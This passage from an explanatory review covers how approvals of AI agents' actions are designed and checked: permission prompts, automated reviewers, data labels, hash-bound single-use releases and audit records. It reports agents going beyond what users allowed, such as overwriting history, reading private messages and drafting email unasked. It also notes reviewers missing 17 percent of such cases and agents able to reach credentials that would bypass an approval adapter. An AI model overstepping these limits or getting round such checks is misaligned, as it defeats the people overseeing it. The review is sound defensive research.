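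Yan's data doesn't explain why this group approved so often. People who chose "never" saw no prompts in that category, so those who did see them may have been less cautious to begin with. But that probably isn't the whole explanation. When the assistant asked to buy travel insurance, 19 of the 31 people who saw the prompt approved. Even if the other four members of the group had all refused, the approval rate would have been 54 percent, compared with 35 percent among people who decided on everything. Perhaps choosing "ask" made some people feel that they had already been careful.

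The results for private information are the most relevant to Ana. Every action in that category was overreach, so choosing "never" would have blocked them all without interfering with the day's tasks. Only 10 of the 35 people chose "never". Of the 23 who chose "ask", 17 later let the assistant read private messages.

Developers tend to make the opposite mistake and write rules that allow too much. About half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version have added a rule allowing certain shell commands. Anthropic notes that many of these rules permit any Python or JavaScript program, which is nearly the same as permitting everything. A useful rule would be narrower, like the one Ben could write about payroll totals.

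### Putting an automated reviewer first

Claude Code's automated reviewer is a language model that works in two stages. A quick check flags suspicious actions, and a slower one reasons about them. In Anthropic's tests, the two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 real actions and missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks to "clean up" proposed code changes hasn't agreed to overwriting the project's history. The user could easily say whether they agreed, so doubts about consent seem a good reason to involve a person.

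The reviewer also has little information about provenance. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the results of those calls, because they might contain text designed to mislead it. Anthropic accepts that the reviewer therefore can't always determine where the agent got a value. In Ana's case, it would receive her request for a memo and the agent's calls to open a budget summary and email the supplier she named. It might well allow the email, because that record doesn't mention payroll. A label recorded by the software could supply the missing fact without exposing the reviewer to the supplier's text.

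Other developers have made similar changes. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can have a separate agent review actions that would reach outside its restricted environment. Cursor's reviewer can open files before deciding, and it explains refusals to the agent so that the agent can try something safer. Gomes and McPeak report that only about 7 percent of chats in this review mode interrupt the user.

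Users may not know which actions need human approval. For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tried five commercial agents. The commercial agents mostly offered either frequent prompts or an automated reviewer that users could barely inspect or control. When Michael and Roesner set Claude's chatbot to "Needs approval", it sometimes created an email draft without asking them.

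Yan's results don't support the idea that screening should also make people more alert by raising the share of requests that are real problems. The model forwarded all 7 overreach actions but only 3 of the required ones to people in the group with screening, so overreach made up 70 percent of that group's prompts, compared with 39 percent for people who decided on everything. Yet the group with screening approved slightly more of the overreach.

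The prompts may have been at fault. They described each action neutrally, with no recommendation, so people had to recognize the overreach themselves. If an automated reviewer or a label check stops Ana's memo, the prompt should also explain why.

### Planted tests and required reasons

Anthropic used planted requests to measure people's attention, but an employer could also use them to keep approvers alert. In Sawyer and Hancock's email experiment, people missed fewer attacks when attacks were more common, which suggests this might work. Nobody has yet shown that planted requests improve approval decisions about agents' actions.

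Raising the share of dangerous-looking requests might take many planted ones. If one real request in 1,000 is dangerous, reaching 5 percent would take about 52 planted requests, because (1 + 52) / (1,000 + 52) ≈ 0.05. The approver would then see 52 false alarms for every real danger. A few planted requests would still be enough to test whether the approver is reading at all, which an approval rate can't measure.

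Requiring a written reason would at least make approval slower than a click. The closest evidence is *To Trust or to Think* (2021), in which Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested designs that made people think before relying on an AI's advice. One design required people to give their own answer before seeing the AI's. The designs reduced overreliance, but people disliked the most effective ones.

The experiments by Yan and Anthropic recorded only whether people allowed an action, so they can't show whether requiring a reason would help. People would probably type something like "ok" into an empty text box. Ana would find it harder to answer automatically if the prompt asked which figures in the memo came from Ben's payroll sheet, though someone facing hundreds of these questions might turn the prompts off.

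### Do labels match how people think?

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* surveyed 21 deployed agent systems as of April 2026. Fifteen asked people to approve actions as the agent worked, but none showed users labels for how far to trust data or tools. Eight of the 59 academic papers in the survey proposed such labels.

Even the designs that require little labelling work, including CaMeL, had no commercial users, so the amount of work seems an incomplete explanation for this gap. The survey's remaining hypothesis is that people naturally judge whether an action is risky, but don't think of data sources as trusted or untrusted.

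A lack of adoption is weak evidence for that conclusion. CaMeL was only about a year old at the time of the survey, and developers may have avoided labels because the checks block legitimate work or because someone has to define labels for every tool. Microsoft has since introduced approval prompts based on labels, so the survey's count is already out of date.

People can also benefit from labels without understanding how they combine, because the software can combine them and name the file that the supplier may not read. Salerno and colleagues' respondents cared about such facts: 62 percent would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 46 percent wanted to see what it had accessed.

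The survey's argument is stronger for integrity labels. Most people understand "private", but Ana might be puzzled to see "untrusted" on an email from a supplier she has dealt with for years. The survey suggests starting with a choice between trusted and untrusted sources and adding detail later, which would be easy to learn but wouldn't clear up Ana's confusion.

Michael and Roesner raise a more practical objection, singling out Prudentia as demanding a lot of users because it relies on them to override its default policies. This may be true of some tasks, but with GPT-5, Prudentia completed most AgentDojo tasks without asking anyone.

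## Guarded Commits and Agent libOS: tying an approval to the data reviewed

A careful approval is of little use if the agent then sends something different from what the approver reviewed. Suppose Ben reads Ana's memo and agrees that the supplier may see the payroll total in it. Before the memo goes out, Ana has the agent add a paragraph about overtime and copy in the supplier's accountant. Ben also corrects a salary in the payroll sheet. If the software stored only "Ben approved", it will still send the memo.

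Failures like this have happened in real products. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories from three agent products, all for flaws that have since been fixed. In 12 of them, the approval didn't cover what the agent did. In the other 5, the approval stayed in force after the facts behind it had changed, for example after a script was rewritten or a policy was tightened.

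Santos-Grueiro proposes checking, when the action takes effect, that a single valid approval covers all of it. Separate checks can pass even when no such approval exists. Suppose Ben approves version 7 of the memo, then approves version 8, then withdraws the second approval. If the system checks only that some approval is still valid and that some approval names the current version, both checks pass, and it sends version 8 without a valid approval.

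Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, cite European payment rules as a precedent. Under those rules, a payer's approval code is tied to the amount and the payee, and changing either voids it. Facts outside the transaction can also matter. In an example from *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026), someone approves payment of an invoice and the company then blocks the vendor. The approval should then no longer count, even though the amount and payee are the same.

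### An approval that the software checks before sending

*Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) begins with a coding agent that proposes a change to a program. Before agents, the person who approved a change usually also held the login needed to merge it. Now the agent may hold that login, so it can merge the change whatever the reviewer decides. The paper's design gives the login to a separate program, the commit adapter, which acts only after checking a record of the reviewer's decision.

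For Ana's memo, the process would be:

1. The software fixes the version of the release policy and notes which earlier approvals are on record.
2. It checks that every path through the agent's plan that ends in sending the memo includes the right kind of approval.
3. Ben reviews a fixed bundle of evidence. The software stores the bundle with his decision, his identity, the policy version and the time.
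4. The adapter checks the record and sends the memo.

The adapter requires four things. The path the agent took must include the required approval. Ben must have decided under the policy and records fixed at the start. The memo's hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, must match the hash of the memo he approved. If the software reused an old decision or applied an automatic rule, the policy must allow that.

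A reviewer can also approve an edited version, and the record then holds hashes of the original, the edit and the result. For example, Ben could delete the sentence about an employee's leave and approve the rest.

None of the four conditions requires the sources to still be current. If Ben corrects the payroll sheet after approving the memo, the memo's hash stays the same and the approval still passes. The adapter also applies the policy version fixed at the start. This helps auditors, but the adapter could miss a rule that the company tightened while the memo was waiting.

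### Reusing past decisions

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the design on 271,035 records of past work, without asking anyone for new approvals. Where the records included the content, the software reproduced its hash in all 252,386 cases. The plan checker correctly judged 999 artificial plans, including ones with missing or unsuitable approval steps.

They then measured how many reviews the software could skip by reusing a past decision, and how often the result differed from the person's actual decision. The percentages are shares of all records.

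| Records | Skipped by reuse | Different result | Skipped by reuse and rules | Different result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33,056 code changes | 0.9% | 0.04% | 8.5% | 0.1% |
| 236,532 machine translations | 16.8% | 5.3% | 25.0% | 10.6% |
| 1,447 writing suggestions | 72.0% | 27.6% | 72.0% | 27.6% |

Much of the difference probably comes from what had to match. For code, the proposed change had to be the same. For translations, only the source passage had to match, and for writing suggestions, only the preceding text and the prompt. In both cases, the software could apply a decision about one draft to a different draft. Ben's approval of one memo should never carry over to a new memo just because both answer the same email.

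The translation rule, which skipped review of short passages that seemed low-risk, did even worse. About 63 percent of the extra reviews it skipped would have ended differently. However, the researchers were able to trace the problem to that rule using the stored records.

A result can differ without being worse, and the researchers didn't compare their design with a working approval system. The old records contained no proof of the reviewers' credentials. The main weakness in practice may be the login. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that coding agents such as Claude Code can typically reach the user's credentials, which would let them bypass the adapter. The design leaves approvals by several people to future work, but Ana's memo may need both Ben's declassification and her own endorsement of the email.

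### When the answer or its evidence changes

Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Approval Integrity and Recovery in LLM Answer Publication*, measured what can happen when a system revises an answer after approving it. A small model answered 100 questions about short texts, and a larger model then revised the answers. The approver was also a model, not a person. It approved 65 of the original answers, and the revision changed 28 of those. The paper's percentages give these counts:

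| What the system publishes | Published | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The revised answer, under the old approval | 65 | 24 |
| Only answers that the revision left unchanged | 37 | 2 |
| The original approved answer | 65 | 12 |
| The revised answer if newly approved, otherwise nothing | 53 | 14 |
| The revised answer if newly approved, otherwise the original | 65 | 18 |

Of the 28 answers that changed, 10 were wrong before revision and 22 were wrong after. An answer counted as wrong if it didn't exactly match a reference answer, so some revisions were marked wrong only because they were longer. The gap between the third and last rows could also be due to chance, since the 95 percent interval runs from 1.7 points fewer errors to 19.6 points more.

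A new approval is also only as reliable as the approver. In a separate test, the same model approved 291 of 302 answers that people had marked as containing unsupported claims. Tying those approvals to the exact text would only have ensured that the system published the text the model had approved, including its unsupported claims.

Alpay and Alpay also simulated a change in the evidence behind each of the 65 approved answers, without changing the answers. The check before publication accepted all 65 because it didn't compare evidence versions, so it couldn't distinguish an approval based on old evidence from one based on current evidence. When the researchers added the evidence version to the check, it rejected all 65.

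### One release to one recipient

Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, includes source versions in the approval. Agent libOS is a runtime that tracks labels and controls what agents may do. Each recipient has a limit on the data it may receive automatically and sometimes a higher limit that requires human approval. Between the two, a person can grant a single-use release, which the software ties to:

- the agent process and the operation
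- the recipient and the current version of the list of recipients
- the hash of the data being sent
- the versions of its sources, and their labels
- the policy for the task
- a deadline, and any relevant facts about the destination

The runtime checks these again just before sending. If the memo's recorded sources traced back to the payroll sheet, Ben's correction to the sheet would void his approval even though the memo hadn't changed.

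The release leaves every label as it was, so the next memo based on the payroll sheet needs its own approval. *APPA* (2026) also limits each approval to one exact call and rules out relaxing labels for a whole session. A release in Agent libOS doesn't count as an endorsement either.

A release must not be used twice, even if the connection fails. The runtime reserves it before sending and normally uses it up on success. If the runtime can confirm that sending never began, the release can remain available. If it can't confirm whether the supplier received the memo, it uses up the release, and the agent may not retry automatically. *HGC* (2026) likewise separates permission to send from sending, and its software uses up the permission just before sending the request.

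In 33 scripted tests of the whole runtime, none of the 119 recorded effects was unauthorized. With a deliberately simple alternative that put a confirmation step around the tools, 20 of 64 effects were unauthorized. The tests covered much more than data releases, and because the plans were scripted, they didn't measure how well people would decide.

### A date or a file path instead of free text

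Ben still has to read the whole memo before granting such a release. The typed releases in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* are much narrower. For example, code can check a file path found in an untrusted error log and allow it only in the field that names the file to edit. The path can't determine which tool runs, and the word "approved" in the log can't mark the action as approved. The software then combines the checked fields, the exact effect and the permission to act into one record, and any later change to them invalidates the record.

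These releases are endorsements, whereas Agent libOS's are declassifications. Ana's reply could use both if it were a form instead of a memo. Code would endorse the delivery week from the supplier's email, and Ben would declassify one number, the payroll total, on a form with no space for a sentence about someone's leave.

On 400 coding tasks, the system completed 231 safely and allowed no unauthorized actions. In 73 of the other 169, the software couldn't read the model's output. In 61, it didn't authorize the proposed change, and in 35, it allowed a change that didn't complete the task. Someone also has to write the rules for each field. An audit of the rules for 24 kinds of action found 18 problems, including free-text fields that were too broad.

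### Asking Ben only when his data would get out

If every email with payroll data somewhere in its lineage needed Ben's approval, he would soon approve them without reading them. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) presents FLOWSEAL, which is meant to consult a data owner only when there is a real decision to make. It identifies owners from existing metadata, such as an email's sender or a document's sharing settings. A summary of two protected records needs authorization for both.

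Code outside the agent intercepts every outgoing message. It allows messages to trusted recipients and blocks those to forbidden ones. For other recipients, a separate model compares the message with the protected records the agent has read, and returns only "safe" or "blocked". If the message is blocked, the agent can request the owner's permission, naming the records, the recipient and the purpose.

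A reply that only confirmed a delivery week would therefore go to the supplier without Ben's approval, while one that included the payroll total would need it. This is more practical than asking him about every joined label, but it lets a model make some declassification decisions alone. If the model wrongly outputs "safe", the reply is sent without Ben's review.

In tests against eight attacks, FLOWSEAL leaked between 0 and 3.3 percent of the sensitive items. It completed 72.4 percent of ordinary tasks, compared with 75.9 percent for the best of the other defences. These tasks didn't require sensitive data, so the tests don't show how often owners would get requests or how well they would answer them.

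FLOWSEAL's formal rules also make an approval broader than it needs to be. Once an owner agrees to a disclosure, the recipient joins the trusted group, and the agent may always write to that group. Combining FLOWSEAL's method for deciding when to ask for approval with Agent libOS's single-use release would avoid this.

Ben's consent may not be enough in any case. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) raises the question of who may consent when an agent's action affects people who never dealt with the agent. Ben owns the payroll sheet, but it contains other employees' salaries, and company policy would have to settle what he may disclose about them.

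### An approval record for the memo

*Beyond Object Validation* (2026) requires each approval to name the type of decision, the approver's role, the version and hash of the item, and the time. It also forbids using an approval of one risk as an approval of another unless a policy allows it. With fields from the other designs added, Ben's record might look like this:

| Field | Entry | What would void the approval |
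|---|---|---|
| Decision | The supplier may read this memo, including the payroll total | Using it to endorse the supplier's email |
| Approver | Ben, owner of the payroll sheet | Ben withdraws it or loses authority over the sheet |
| Action | One email from Ana's agent | A second email, or a post elsewhere |
| Recipient | The supplier's address, no copies | Adding the supplier's accountant |
| Content | Memo, version 3, with its hash | Any edit to the memo |
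| Sources | Payroll sheet v12, price list v2, budget summary v4 and the supplier's email, each with its hash | A new version of any source |
| Labels | Readable by Ana only; untrusted | A new restriction on any source |
| Policy | Release policy, version 5 | A new version of the policy |
| Evidence shown | Saved copy of what Ben's screen displayed | Nothing, as this is kept for auditors |
| Time | Approved Tuesday 10:40, valid until Friday 17:00 | The deadline passes |

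If Ana corrects a spelling mistake, Ben has to approve the memo again. A new price list would also require a new approval, although it is public and unrelated to payroll. A second email from the supplier wouldn't void the approval unless the agent used it to redraft the memo.

Strict rules like these produce more prompts, which could bring back rubber-stamping. To limit this, the software could show Ben only what has changed since his last approval. The company might also decide that new versions of public sources don't matter for confidentiality. Letting a model judge which edits to the memo are minor would be riskier, since a one-word edit can identify an employee.

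### What the record proves

With this record, an auditor could establish which version of the memo Ben's account approved, for whom, under which policy and from which recorded sources. The auditor could also compare hashes to check whether the agent sent that version. The auditor could use the stored evidence that Bindschaedler and colleagues describe to reconstruct what the software had prepared for Ben to review, but not anything he learned elsewhere, such as in a phone call with Ana.

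Zhang acknowledges, however, that an administrator with direct access to Agent libOS's database could alter the evidence. A digital signature from Ben's phone would make forgery harder, but Kodathala and colleagues point out that the phone signs a code without displaying what the code stands for. The signature shows that Ben's phone approved that code, but it shows that the right memo was on his screen only if the software that drew the screen was trustworthy.

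Even an accurate screen doesn't prove that Ben read it. The software could record that he had the payroll sheet open for 40 seconds, but he might have been answering the phone. Asking him to type the figure he was releasing would give better evidence that he had found it in the memo. He could still copy the number without noticing that, together with last month's total, it revealed a new employee's salary.
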